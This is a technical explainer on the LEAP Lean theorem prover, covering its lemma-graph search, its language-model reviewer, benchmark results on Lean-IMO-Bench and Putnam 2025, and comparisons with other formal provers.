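LEAP then calls the procedure on the first lemma, which may lead to a new sketch with smaller lemmas of its own. It searches depth-first, completing everything beneath one lemma before starting the next. If a lemma fails, the procedure returns `false`, and LEAP backtracks to the goal above it and tries another blueprint. Lemmas that LEAP has proved stay in the graph even if it gives up on the sketch that introduced them.

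### Goals, sketches and shared lemmas

Each node in the graph is either a goal or a sketch. A goal is an OR node because one successful sketch is enough to prove it, and a sketch is an AND node because all of its lemmas need proofs. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same definition for a later prover and treats a direct proof as a sketch with no lemmas, which succeeds immediately because nothing is left to prove. Once the first goal has a proof, a reader can recover the whole argument by starting at that goal, choosing one successful sketch for each goal, and following all of that sketch's lemmas.

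A small invented case shows the rule at work. Suppose the theorem is that 6 divides n(n + 1)(2n + 1) for every natural number n, and that LEAP has produced two sketches:

```text
Goal: 6 divides n(n + 1)(2n + 1)
│
├── Sketch 1 (needs both lemmas)
│   ├── E: 2 divides n(n + 1)
│   └── F: 3 divides n(n + 1)
│
└── Sketch 2 (needs both lemmas)
    ├── E: the same node as in Sketch 1
    └── H: 3 divides n(n + 1)(2n + 1)
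```

Both sketches are logically valid. If 2 and 3 both divide n(n + 1), then 6 divides n(n + 1) and any multiple of it, so Lean would accept Sketch 1 even though F is false. When n = 1, for example, n(n + 1) is 2, which is not divisible by 3. In Sketch 2, H is true because one of n, n + 1 and 2n + 1 is always a multiple of 3.

Suppose E and H each take ten model calls to prove, and LEAP gives up on F after 30. Working depth-first, LEAP proves E, fails on F, and moves to Sketch 2. E is already proved, so it only needs to prove H. The total is 10 + 30 + 10 = 50 calls. In a tree, each sketch would have its own copy of E, so LEAP would have to prove E again, for a total of 60 calls.

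Ten calls is a small saving, but repeated lemmas can multiply from level to level. Suppose a theorem depends on two lemmas, both of those depend on the same two lemmas one level down, and so on for ten levels. A graph would hold 21 goals, counting the theorem and two lemmas per level. A tree would hold 2,047, because it needs a separate copy of each lemma for every path that leads to it. Few real proofs overlap that much, and when sketches share no lemmas, the graph is no smaller than the tree. Still, LEAP solved more of the benchmark with a graph than with a tree.

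Sharing works only if the model recognizes when it can reuse a lemma. One sketch might state E as "2 divides n(n + 1)" and another as "the remainder when n(n + 1) is divided by 2 is 0". These are mathematically equivalent, but they are different statements in Lean. The state reader shows the model related lemmas before the model writes a new plan, which makes it more likely to cite an existing lemma than to write a variant.

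A blueprint can also include lemmas that its own sketch doesn't use. Kung and colleagues call this anticipatory lemma planning and illustrate it with problem A6 from the 2025 Putnam, where the graph contains several such lemmas alongside the ones the theorem needs. The reasoning is that a model planning the whole theorem may propose an identity that will help later, which a model working on a narrow inequality three levels down might miss. LEAP stores the lemma's statement so that later calls can use it. Since the current sketch doesn't depend on the lemma, a bad guess doesn't block the proof, but it adds to the material that later calls may have to process.

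### A sketch for a problem about polynomials

PBBasic006, from the easier half of Lean-IMO-Bench, starts with an endless sequence of integers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, with c₀ not zero. For each k, the first k + 1 of them define a polynomial:

P(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … + cₖxᵏ

The task is to prove that for some k, this polynomial has fewer than k distinct real roots. It can never have more than k, so this means proving that no sequence of integers gives k distinct real roots for every k.

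LEAP's sketch defines a number K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂, which depends on only the first three integers. It then chooses k to be K + 1, or 2 if that is larger. What remains is to show that this k works, and the sketch reduces the task to four lemmas:

| Name in the sketch | What the lemma states |
|---|---|
| `root_count_bound_implies_eq` | If P does not have fewer than k distinct real roots, it has exactly k of them, and its degree is k. |
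| `k_le_K_of_eq` | If k is at least 2, and P has degree k and exactly k distinct real roots, then k ≤ K. |
| `k_target_ge_two` | The chosen k is at least 2. |
| `k_target_gt_K` | The chosen k is greater than K. |

The main proof is by contradiction and takes only a few lines. Suppose the chosen k does not work. By the first lemma, P has degree k and exactly k distinct real roots. The chosen k is at least 2, so the second lemma applies and gives k ≤ K. But the fourth lemma gives K < k. The `linarith` tactic, which handles simple inequalities, then finishes the proof.

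When this sketch compiles, Lean has checked that the definitions and the statements of the four lemmas are valid Lean code, and that the theorem follows if all four lemmas are true. It has not checked whether any of the lemmas is true. Almost all the difficulty of the problem is in the second lemma, k ≤ K. The other three are routine. The first restates the fact that a nonzero polynomial has no more roots than its degree, and the last two follow from how the sketch chose k.

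To see why that lemma holds, call the roots r₁, …, rₖ. None of them is zero, because P(0) = c₀ and c₀ is not zero. The polynomial therefore factors as

P(x) = c₀(1 − x/r₁)(1 − x/r₂)…(1 − x/rₖ)

Multiplying this out gives the first few coefficients. If S is the sum of all the inverses 1/rᵢ, and T is the sum of the products of each pair of them, then c₁ = −c₀S and c₂ = c₀T. Hence K = c₁² − 2c₀c₂ = c₀²(S² − 2T). Squaring a sum gives the sum of the squares plus twice the products of pairs, so S² − 2T is just the sum of the squares, and

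K = c₀²/r₁² + c₀²/r₂² + … + c₀²/rₖ²

So K is a sum of k positive numbers. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the average of k such numbers is at least the kth root of their product. If the product is at least 1, the average is also at least 1, and the sum is at least k.

The product of the roots is c₀/cₖ up to sign, so the product of the k terms is c₀²ᵏ⁻² × cₖ². Both c₀ and cₖ are nonzero integers, c₀ by assumption and cₖ because P has degree k. Their squares are therefore at least 1, and so is the product. Therefore K ≥ k, which proves the lemma.

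For example, x² − 5x + 6 has roots 2 and 3. Its coefficients are c₀ = 6, c₁ = −5 and c₂ = 1, so K = 25 − 12 = 13. The two terms are 36/4 = 9 and 36/9 = 4, which add up to 13 and have a product of 36. For any sequence that begins 6, −5, 1, the sketch uses k = 14. Whatever integers come next, the polynomial that stops at x¹⁴ has fewer than 14 distinct real roots.

The lemma needs the assumption that k is at least 2. When k is 1, the polynomial does not include c₂, so c₂ can be chosen to make K arbitrarily negative. For example, if the sequence begins 1, 1, 5, then the polynomial 1 + x has one real root, but K is −9. A separate lemma in the sketch, `k_target_ge_two`, rules out this case.

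### From the hard lemma to smaller ones

In Kung and colleagues' example, LEAP next writes a blueprint for k ≤ K that uses the argument above without the divisions. For each root rᵢ, the proof multiplies cₖ by all the other roots, which gives c₀/rᵢ up to a sign. For x² − 5x + 6, the results are 3 and 2, and their squares are 9 and 4 as before. Avoiding division suits Lean because many mathlib lemmas about division require a proof that the divisor is not zero.

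The blueprint proposes seven smaller lemmas and a ten-step outline for combining them. Two lemmas are about polynomials. One extracts a coefficient from the sum that defines P, and the other counts P's roots. The other five are facts about multisets, which are collections where order doesn't matter but repeats count, and are general enough that they could be used in other parts of a proof too. One of these five is the inequality of means in the form the proof needs: if nonnegative numbers have a product of at least 1, their sum is at least as large as their count.

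Two of the multiset lemmas are false as written. According to the first, if one leaves out each of a multiset's n elements in turn, multiplies the rest, and adds up the results, the total equals the sum of all products of n − 1 elements. This fails for the empty multiset. The left side is a sum of no terms, which is 0. On the right, Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0 for natural numbers, and the sum of all products of 0 elements is 1 by convention, so the lemma reduces to 0 = 1. The second has the same flaw for multisets with fewer than two elements.

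Neither flaw affects the intended argument, where k is at least 2 and there are at least two roots. But both lemmas are false as stated, so they can't be proved in Lean. If LEAP copied them into a sketch unchanged, the sketch could compile, but the search would then get stuck on them. LEAP must have either added an assumption about the size of the multiset or found another route, since it solved every problem in the easier half except those in geometry.

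### Why LEAP needs a reviewer

It is easy to write a sketch that compiles but makes no progress. For any theorem, a model can propose a lemma with the same statement and a new name, leave its proof as `sorry`, and prove the theorem by citing the lemma. Lean will accept this because the theorem does follow from the lemma, but the agent still has to prove the same statement.

Kung and colleagues found a slightly less obvious case of circular reasoning when they ran LEAP without its reviewer on problem A5 from the 2025 Putnam, which is about zigzag permutations. The agent had to show that two sets of permutations, A and B, had the same number of members. It first replaced both sizes with longer expressions from their definitions and proposed a lemma that these expressions were equal. To prove that lemma, it turned the expressions back into the sizes of A and B and proposed another lemma, that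 A and B have the same number of members. Both steps compiled. Because the new lemma had a different name from the original goal, the agent treated it as new and repeated the cycle until its budget ran out.

The check for cycles doesn't catch this, because a lemma with a new name is a new node, and an arrow to a new node can't close a loop. Comparing the text of the two statements would catch this duplicate, but it would miss one in which the agent had rearranged the equation or replaced a term with its definition, as it had done one step earlier. Recognizing such cases takes some understanding of what the statements mean.

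LEAP therefore uses a language model to judge the proposed lemmas. This reviewer checks whether they are relevant to the goal, make the problem easier, and offer a plausible way to finish the proof. If the lemmas fail this review, LEAP drops the sketch and tries another plan. A good reviewer would also reject Sketch 1 in the toy case, since trying n = 1 shows that F is false.

The reviewer is a language model and can be wrong. If it approves a bad sketch, LEAP wastes time on it, and if it rejects a good one, LEAP may miss the easiest proof or fail to find any. Neither mistake can cause LEAP to accept a false proof, because every proof still has to compile in Lean. It is therefore sensible to let the reviewer guide the search. On A5, at least, its judgment made the difference between success and failure.

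AlphaProof Nexus often failed on Erdős problems because it produced empty sketches, even though it was told to avoid them. This suggests that instructions alone aren't enough, and supports using a separate check like LEAP's.

### Other ways to search the same kind of graph

LEAP's reviewer accepts or rejects a sketch but doesn't rank the ones it accepts. LEAP then chooses what to work on next in depth-first order. This keeps the search focused on completing one argument, but LEAP can spend a long time on the first lemma of a sketch whose second lemma is false. In the toy case this did little harm, because Sketch 2 also needed E. Otherwise, the ten calls spent on E would have been wasted. Kung and colleagues describe their search as simple and suggest that language models could guide the choice among branches.

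LEVER, the prover that Jain and colleagues published in October 2026, does this by estimating effort. The estimates combine according to the same AND-OR rule. A sketch takes the total effort of its lemmas, since it needs them all, and a goal takes the effort of its easiest option, since one is enough. A false lemma takes infinite effort. If E and H take ten calls each, Sketch 1 takes infinitely many because of F, and Sketch 2 takes 20, so the goal takes 20. An agent with exact figures would never start on Sketch 1. Real agents have to estimate them, and LEVER updates its estimates based on what each attempt took.

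If two lemmas in a proof both depend on a third, adding up the work each one requires counts the third twice, although the agent has to prove it only once. Jain and colleagues point out that counting shared lemmas correctly makes it NP-hard in general to find the proof in a graph that takes the least work, so no known method is fast in every case. LEVER uses an approximation that counts the work for each shared lemma in only one of the places that need it. LEAP avoids the problem because it looks for any proof, not the one that takes the least work.

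Once LEAP has accepted a sketch, it works on the lemmas below it without reorganizing what is above. Kung and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because local failures don't disturb the rest of the plan. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026), published the same month as LEAP, argues that provers which keep splitting lemmas into smaller ones can repeatedly waste effort on a strategy that was never going to work.

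The system starts by writing a blueprint for the entire theorem, a single Lean file of definitions and lemmas, and then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel. When a prover fails, it reports either that the lemma seems false, in which case it may include a formal proof of the negation, or that the lemma seems true but too hard to prove. A model then reads all the reports together and rewrites the blueprint. It can correct a false statement, split a hard lemma, or change which lemmas depend on which, and it keeps the proofs that still apply.

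In Chung and colleagues' tests, most of the solved problems needed a revised blueprint. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 Putnam problems in Lean, the first blueprint was enough for 200 problems, and up to 16 rounds of rewriting raised the total to 508. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and a different benchmark from Lean-IMO-Bench, so comparing the figures can't show which design is better.

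Goedel-Architect and LEAP handle false lemmas differently. When Goedel-Architect proves that a lemma is false, it uses that proof to revise the blueprint, and can repair the statement while leaving the rest of the plan alone. The LEAP workflow that Kung and colleagues describe has no step for disproving a lemma. If the reviewer doesn't notice the error beforehand, LEAP has to give up on the lemma and make a new plan for the goal above it. This can waste a lot of work when the error is as small as the missing assumption in the multiset lemmas.

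## The benchmark behind the 70%

Kung and colleagues wanted to test LEAP on harder problems than those in miniF2F and PutnamBench, two common Lean benchmarks that they regard as saturated because strong provers already solve most of the problems. They based Lean-IMO-Bench on the 60 problems of IMO-ProofBench, a test of prose proofs that Luong, Hwang and colleagues introduced in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). The problems need only elementary mathematics, but their solutions tend to be long and to depend on an unusual idea.

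Luong and colleagues call the easier 30 problems the Basic set and the harder 30 the Advanced set. The Basic set consists mostly of reworded contest problems, and its difficulty ranges from below IMO level to the level of IMO problems 2 and 5. The Advanced set consists of five complete six-problem exams, and includes problems as hard as problems 3 and 6, which are usually the hardest at the IMO. IMO medalists wrote three of the exams from scratch. The other two are an altered version of the 2024 IMO and the unaltered 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO).

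The benchmark supports three tasks. In the prose task, a model writes an ordinary proof and human graders give it up to seven points, as at the IMO. In formal theorem proving, a system receives only the Lean statement and must produce a proof that compiles. Formal proof translation has the same goal, but the system also receives a correct prose proof. LEAP's 70% is its score on formal theorem proving, which gives no partial credit.

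### The score by field

With Gemini 3.1 Pro and two rollouts per problem, LEAP solved 25 Basic problems and 17 Advanced ones. Kung and colleagues report percentages for each field, which correspond to these counts:

| Field | Basic | Advanced | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 16 of 16 |
| Number theory | 8 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 |
| Combinatorics | 8 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
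| Geometry | 1 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 14 |
| All fields | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 42 of 60 |

LEAP solved every problem in algebra and number theory, including the Advanced ones. Of its 18 failures, 12 were in geometry and six in Advanced combinatorics. Without geometry, its score would be 40 of 46, or 87%.

### Why geometry is hard in Lean

Kung and colleagues found that all the systems they tested did badly in geometry. They attribute this to the lack of specialized geometry tools, and say they kept geometry in the benchmark to test general-purpose reasoning without them. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such tools in *MechGeo*. They describe difficulties both in stating a geometry problem correctly and in proving it.

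A contestant reads an olympiad problem together with a diagram, which settles many details that the text leaves out. For example, "D lies on BC" could mean any of the following in Lean:

```lean
Collinear ℝ {B, D, C}  -- D is on the line through B and C
Wbtw ℝ B D C           -- D is on the segment from B to C, ends included
Sbtw ℝ B D C           -- D is strictly between B and C
```

The first version also has a hidden flaw, since it is true for every D when B and C are the same point. All three versions compile, so Lean gives no warning when the writer picks the wrong one.

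Two of the 14 geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench contain mistakes of this kind. Shen and colleagues proved in Lean that both are false as written, by constructing counterexamples. In Basic problem 28, a circle touches two sides of a triangle at X and Y. The Lean statement required only that X and Y lie on the lines through those sides, so they could fall outside the triangle, where the conclusion fails.

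Advanced problem 10 asks for a proof that a point T stays on one fixed circle while another point, X, moves along a line. T is the second point where two other circles meet, but the Lean statement allowed those circles to coincide. They coincide for one position of X, and almost every point on them then counts as T. The fixed circle would therefore have to be that shared circle. But for another position of X, a point not on that circle also counts as T, so no fixed circle exists.

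No system can prove more than 58 of the 60 original statements. LEAP proved 42, which is 72% of the provable ones. Zhou reported 59 for Maestro, so that total must include at least one corrected statement or a disproof counted as a solution.

Lean experts had checked all 60 statements, but people easily miss errors like these. In a separate test, Shen and colleagues asked three experts to judge 200 geometry statements that a language model had written in Lean. By majority vote, the experts accepted 157 as faithful to the original problems, but the team's prover then found counterexamples to 22 of those.

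Even a correct statement can be hard to prove. A contestant might add a line to the diagram and compare angles. A computer can instead give every point coordinates, which turns the assumptions into polynomial equations p₁ = 0, …, pₙ = 0 and the conclusion into another equation, q = 0. To prove the conclusion, it is enough to find polynomials c₁, …, cₙ such that

q = c₁p₁ + … + cₙpₙ

since the right-hand side is zero whenever all the assumptions hold. Lean can check such an identity, but finding the multipliers usually takes computer algebra software, and the calculation can become enormous. For problem 1 of the 2008 IMO, a direct translation gives 16 quadratic equations in 22 variables.

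MechGeo first plans a geometric proof and then converts only selected steps into equations. For the 2008 problem, this replaced the large system with six small ones of ten variables each and two short calculations to combine them. With GPT-5.6 Sol as its model, MechGeo proved the 12 true geometry statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, and the other two after experts had repaired them. Shen and colleagues describe the 12 as first proofs, but their own comparison lists two of them as proved by LEAP, so at most ten were new.

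GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than the model LEAP used, which could explain part of the difference between 12 and two. But the tools clearly matter. On 231 other geometry statements, with a different model, MechGeo's prover solved 73, compared with 29 without external computer algebra and 19 when it also lacked the tools for converting geometry into polynomials.

### What the other systems' scores measure

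In their introduction, Kung and colleagues also give a figure of 5% for specialized provers, which is the share of problems that Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved at least once in 128 attempts. Gemini scored 11.7% by that measure. The "under 10%" given for Gemini fits only its average per attempt. The figures for Aristotle and LEAP are for two rollouts.

| System | Tries per problem | Basic | Advanced | Total | Total without geometry |
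|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 attempts | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 60 (5.0%) | 3 of 46 (6.5%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 128 attempts | 6 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 7 of 60 (11.7%) | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| Hilbert | 2 rollouts | 11 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 13 of 60 (21.7%) | 13 of 46 (28.3%) |
| Aristotle | 2 rollouts | 23 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 29 of 60 (48.3%) | 28 of 46 (60.9%) |
| LEAP | 2 rollouts | 25 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 42 of 60 (70.0%) | 40 of 46 (87.0%) |

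With 128 attempts each, Gemini, a general-purpose model, solved more than twice as many problems as the specialized Goedel-Prover. This result supports Kung and colleagues' case that general-purpose models can write formal proofs, but mixing the two measures hides it. Both totals are small, and an attempt by Gemini probably costs more than one by the smaller Goedel-Prover.

Hilbert, which combines these two models, solved 13 problems, more than the two could have solved between them in 128 attempts each. Aristotle did nearly as well as LEAP on the Basic set but far worse on the Advanced set. LEAP's 13-problem lead over Aristotle consisted of 11 problems in algebra and number theory combined, one in combinatorics and one in geometry. The November version of the paper also tests Numina-Lean-Agent, whose best score lies between Aristotle's and LEAP's.

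The gap between Gemini's seven problems and LEAP's 42 is harder to interpret, because a rollout may include hundreds or thousands of model calls. Kung and colleagues report token counts (tokens are short pieces of text) only for the Putnam problems. LEAP used about 10 million tokens on the longest of these, A5. If an average call took 5,000 tokens, that would be 2,000 calls.

More calls do not necessarily use many more tokens in total. LEAP used an average of 2.3 million tokens per Putnam problem, about as many as 128 attempts of 18,000 tokens each. The more important difference is that Gemini's 128 attempts were independent. The model never received an error message, so it could not correct even a misspelled lemma name.

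In *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a complete proof, then revise it for up to 32 turns using Lean's error messages. The model had no graph of lemmas and no reviewer. In some runs, it could also search mathlib for useful lemmas. Two LEAP authors, Kung and Peng, also worked on this paper.

| How Gemini 3.1 Pro worked | Basic | Advanced | Total |
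|---|---|---|---|
| 128 independent attempts | 6 | 1 | 7 of 60 |
| Up to 8 turns with error messages | 12 | 7 | 19 of 60 |
| Up to 32 turns with error messages | 16 | 8 | 24 of 60 |
| Up to 32 turns with error messages and the best-scoring library search | 21 | 10 | 31 of 60 |
| LEAP, two rollouts | 25 | 17 | 42 of 60 |

Eight turns with error messages worked far better than 128 attempts without them. With 32 turns, this simple loop closed about half of the gap between Gemini and LEAP. With library search, it solved 31 problems, two more than Aristotle. That was the best result among the eight combinations of search method and memory settings that Xu and colleagues tried, and the others solved between 24 and 30.

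The headline comparison therefore shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro can prove many more of these problems when it works with Lean than when it writes each proof without feedback. It does not show that LEAP's design is responsible for the whole gain. LEAP proved 11 more problems than the best version of the loop, seven of them in the Advanced set, and some of that lead may come from a larger budget. The loop had one run per problem, while LEAP had two rollouts, each of which could try many plans.

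### Whether Lean is the bottleneck

Kung and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is Lean, not mathematical reasoning, partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro's prose proofs scored 55.2% on the Basic set and 17.6% on the Advanced set. These are percentages of the available points, not of problems solved. Each set is worth 210 points, so the model earned 37 points on the Advanced set, enough for at most five complete proofs. LEAP, using a newer model, proved 17 of the same 30 problems in Lean. The Advanced score is therefore poor evidence that models could already solve these problems in prose.

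Newer scores for prose proofs vary. On the leaderboard from Luong and colleagues, where human experts graded the proofs, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 18.6% on the Advanced set in November 2025, barely more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 Pro scored 28.6%. Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench*, a page that collects results from elsewhere, lists 30% for Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026. Neither list includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model LEAP uses.

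Systems designed to spend longer on each problem did much better. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO scored 65.7% on the Advanced set. Wizwand lists 76.7% for its successor, Gemini 3 Deep Think, and 91.9% for Aletheia, a Google agent for mathematical research. So by the time LEAP appeared, some systems could solve most of the Advanced problems in prose. But the ordinary Gemini models, answering once, still failed on most of them, so mathematical reasoning was a bottleneck for those models too.

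When a problem asks for an answer, its Lean statement already contains that answer, so a system may also prove the Lean version of a problem it would have failed to solve in prose.

The team's other evidence, the translation test, is stronger. Even when given a correct prose proof of each problem, Gemini solved no more problems in Lean than it did without one. Its average success rate stayed at 4.6% on the Basic set and rose from 0.2% to 0.8% on the Advanced set. It solved only one Advanced problem in each case, so it succeeded in about 6% of attempts at that problem without a proof and 24% with one. If it was the same problem both times, the prose proof may have helped a lot with it. On the problems Gemini still couldn't solve, having the argument was not enough to write a long Lean proof without feedback.

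This does not mean that finding the argument was easy. A formal proof takes both an idea and error-free Lean code. If the model cannot write the code in one attempt, giving it the idea will not raise its score, even if it could never have found the idea itself.

LEAP's failures suggest that the bottleneck depends on the field. Luong and colleagues also tested models on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 olympiad problems graded only on the final answer, without Lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.3% in geometry, close to its 73.4% in algebra and 77.1% in number theory, but only 48.0% in combinatorics. Experts had rated about as many number theory problems as combinatorics problems at the hardest level, so rated difficulty does not explain the gap.

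LEAP's weakness in geometry therefore seems to come mainly from Lean's lack of geometry tools, though the geometry questions in IMO-AnswerBench mostly ask for angles and lengths, which may be easier than proofs. In Advanced combinatorics, the mathematics is a more likely obstacle, because LEAP proved all eight Basic combinatorics problems and so can write at least some combinatorics in Lean. One could test this directly by giving LEAP correct prose proofs of the six problems it failed. If it could then prove them in Lean, it had been missing the mathematical ideas.

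### Whether Gemini had seen the problems

A high score means less if the model saw the problems or their solutions during training. Kung and colleagues do not give a training cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro or describe any check for leaked problems. The dates of the problems narrow down what the model could have seen.

Most of the Basic problems have sources that were public long before. The first, for example, is from the 2019 IMO. The 2024 IMO took place in July and the 2025 USAMO in March, and solutions to olympiad problems usually appear online soon afterward. The 18 new problems became public when Luong and colleagues released their benchmarks in November 2025.

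That release also included 1,000 graded solutions to the Advanced problems, divided roughly equally among four grades, so about 250 are fully correct. If the training data for Gemini 3.1 Pro extended past November 2025, that data could include correct proofs of some of the new problems. The Lean versions of the statements were not released until LEAP.

Prose scores suggest that familiarity with a problem can make a large difference for some models:

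| System | 18 new problems | Six USAMO 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (heavy) | 11.1% | 76.2% |
| o3 | 15.1% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15.9% | 19.0% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 61.1% | 69.0% |

Luong and colleagues regard the largest gaps as possible signs of overfitting, where a model does well on familiar problems without a matching general ability. The USAMO problems may be easier, but GPT-5 scored about the same on both groups, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain all of Grok's gap. Rewording problems helps against memorization, and on IMO-AnswerBench every model did worse after experts altered the problems. But the USAMO problems in the Advanced set kept their original wording.

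LEAP solved 17 of the 30 Advanced problems. Only 12 of the 30 came from public contests, so it must have solved at least five of the new ones. Kung and colleagues do not break the result down by source, so it is unclear whether LEAP did better on the older problems.

Leakage could have raised LEAP's score, but it is unlikely to be the main reason LEAP beat Gemini alone, because both used the same model, trained on the same data. LEAP may still have made better use of a remembered solution, since it plans in prose and then corrects its Lean code. Leakage is more likely to have distorted the comparison with Aristotle, which uses a different model that may have been trained on different problems.

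## All twelve Putnam 2025 problems

LEAP's second headline result comes from the Putnam contest of 6 December 2025, which the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) runs. In the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), the top human score is 110 out of 120, the average about 10 and the median 2. LEAP proved all 12 problems in Lean, with two rollouts per problem. Kung and colleagues ran four other systems on the same problems:

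| System | Tries per problem | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 128 attempts | None |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 attempts | None |
| Hilbert | 2 rollouts | 4 (A2, A3, A4, B6) |
| Aristotle | 2 rollouts | 9 (all but A5, B5, B6) |
| LEAP | 2 rollouts | 12 |

LEAP matched the best earlier results, the perfect scores reported for AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent in January 2026. Aristotle solved ten problems in Liu and colleagues' comparison, missing A5 and B4. It solved every problem except A5 in at least one of the two tests.

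As on Lean-IMO-Bench, Gemini worked without Lean's feedback, so the jump from zero to 12 doesn't show how much LEAP's design contributed.

### Twelve proofs and 120 points

Putnam contestants have six hours, split into two sittings, for all 12 problems, and they write their proofs in prose. Each problem is worth ten points. The MAA's *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026) lists the top 507 contestants' marks on each problem, and nearly all the marks are close to 0 or 10. Of more than 6,000 marks, five are 4s and none are 5s or 6s, but 297 are 8s or 9s. An 8 or 9 usually means a proof with a small gap. Lean would reject such a proof, so a formal solve rate would give it no credit.

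Gemini's zero doesn't mean it would have scored zero in the contest, where it could have written in prose and earned partial credit. LEAP's 12 proofs also don't show that it would have beaten the top student under contest rules, because its runtimes add up to almost 14 hours and it could retry a problem if the first rollout failed.

LEAP may also have been given answers that contestants had to find. Problem A4, for example, asks for the smallest size of matrix that allows a certain arrangement of 2,025 matrices. Contestants had to find the answer, 3, but LEAP's Lean statement may have included it, as the statements in Lean-IMO-Bench include theirs. Kung and colleagues say that LEAP received the Lean statements and no prose proofs.

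AxiomProver worked under conditions closer to those of the contest. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), a proctor sent the company each half of the exam after that half had begun, and AxiomProver had proved eight problems by the end of the exam. It proved the other four, including A5, over the following days.

### Problem A5

Problem A5 is about orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. Each number after the first is either higher or lower than the one before it, so every ordering has a pattern of rises and falls. For example, the ordering 2, 4, 1, 3 rises, falls and rises. The task is to find which patterns have the most orderings, for every n from 2 upward.

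The answer is the two zigzag patterns, which alternate between rising and falling. Four numbers have 24 orderings and eight patterns. Only one ordering rises three times, while three rise twice and then fall, and five rise, fall and rise again.

One of the proofs in *Solutions to the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, by Bhargava, Kedlaya and Ng, splits each ordering at its largest number. That number must have a rise before it and a fall after it, except at either end of the ordering, where only one of these applies. If it is in position k, there are C(n − 1, k − 1) ways to choose which of the remaining n − 1 numbers go on its left. The two sides can then be arranged independently, and arranging each is a smaller version of the same counting problem.

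The smallest number works the same way, except that it has to be in a valley. Adding the two counts includes every ordering twice:

2 × (number of orderings) = sum over all peaks and valleys of C(n − 1, k − 1) × (left arrangements) × (right arrangements)

Here are the terms for two of the patterns with four numbers:

| Position of the cut | Rise, fall, rise | Rise, rise, fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
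| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum | 10 | 6 |
| Orderings (half the sum) | 5 | 3 |

The 0 appears because the second position in "rise, rise, fall" is neither a peak nor a valley, so neither the largest nor the smallest number can go there. In a zigzag, every position is a peak or a valley, so no term is 0. The pieces on either side of a cut are also zigzags. If zigzags have the most orderings at every shorter length, each term is as large as possible, so zigzags have the most orderings at this length too.

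Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver both came up with this idea of cutting the ordering. It takes a couple of paragraphs in prose, but AxiomProver's Lean proof is 2,054 lines long. Numina-Lean-Agent's is 3,263 lines, excluding comments and blank lines.

Most of the extra work is in formalizing the word "cut". A human reader can see at once that an ordering splits into two shorter ones. In Lean, the prover has to define a function that turns each ordering into a choice of numbers and two shorter orderings. It has to renumber each piece from 1 without changing where it rises and falls, then prove that every combination of pieces comes from exactly one original ordering. A cut at either end also leaves an empty piece, which needs separate treatment. The lemma that LEAP failed to prove without its reviewer, which states that two sets of permutations have the same size, is this kind of bookkeeping.

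A5 took each of LEAP, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent longer than any other problem, and LEAP needed both of its rollouts. Some other problems were harder for people. Of the top 507 contestants, 19 earned full marks on A5, compared with 16 on B5, 12 on B6 and six each on A4 and A6.

### Model calls and tokens

In the June version of the paper, Kung and colleagues measured LEAP's effort in calls to Gemini. The count ranged from 46 for B2, which compares two centers of mass, to about 3,000 for A5. The finished proofs were about 300 to 2,000 lines long.

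The November version gives token counts instead. LEAP used about 28 million tokens in total, more than a third of them on A5. AxiomProver used 105 million in total, but slightly fewer than LEAP on A5. Kung and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because the systems use different models and may count tokens differently. LEAP's figures for the individual problems add up to only about 26 million. Those figures are rounded, but rounding probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

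LEAP's two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile. Dividing the November token counts by the June call counts gives about 21,000 tokens per call for B2, 3,300 for A5, and under 400 for A3 and A6. Four hundred tokens is roughly 300 English words, too few for a typical call that has to work out a proof or write a substantial piece of Lean, even before counting the instructions and goal the model reads. The two versions probably describe different runs or count different things, and either would make the tokens-per-call figures for the other problems unreliable too.

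### The runtimes added in November

The November version also compares runtimes. The table sets them beside the number of top contestants who earned full marks on each problem:

| Problem | Full marks among the top 507 | LEAP (minutes) | AxiomProver (minutes) | Numina-Lean-Agent (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 412 | 13 | 110 | 97 |
| A2 | 258 | 59 | 185 | 30 |
| A3 | 140 | 34 | 165 | 44 |
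| A4 | 6 | 61 | 107 | 169 |
| A5 | 19 | 122 | 518 | 2,040 |
| A6 | 6 | 90 | 259 | 89 |
| B1 | 432 | 113 | 270 | 55 |
| B2 | 237 | 33 | 65 | 142 |
| B3 | 297 | 70 | 43 | 30 |
| B4 | 30 | 61 | 112 | 308 |
| B5 | 16 | 61 | 354 | 88 |
| B6 | 12 | 105 | 494 | 797 |
| Total | | 822 | 2,682 | 3,889 |

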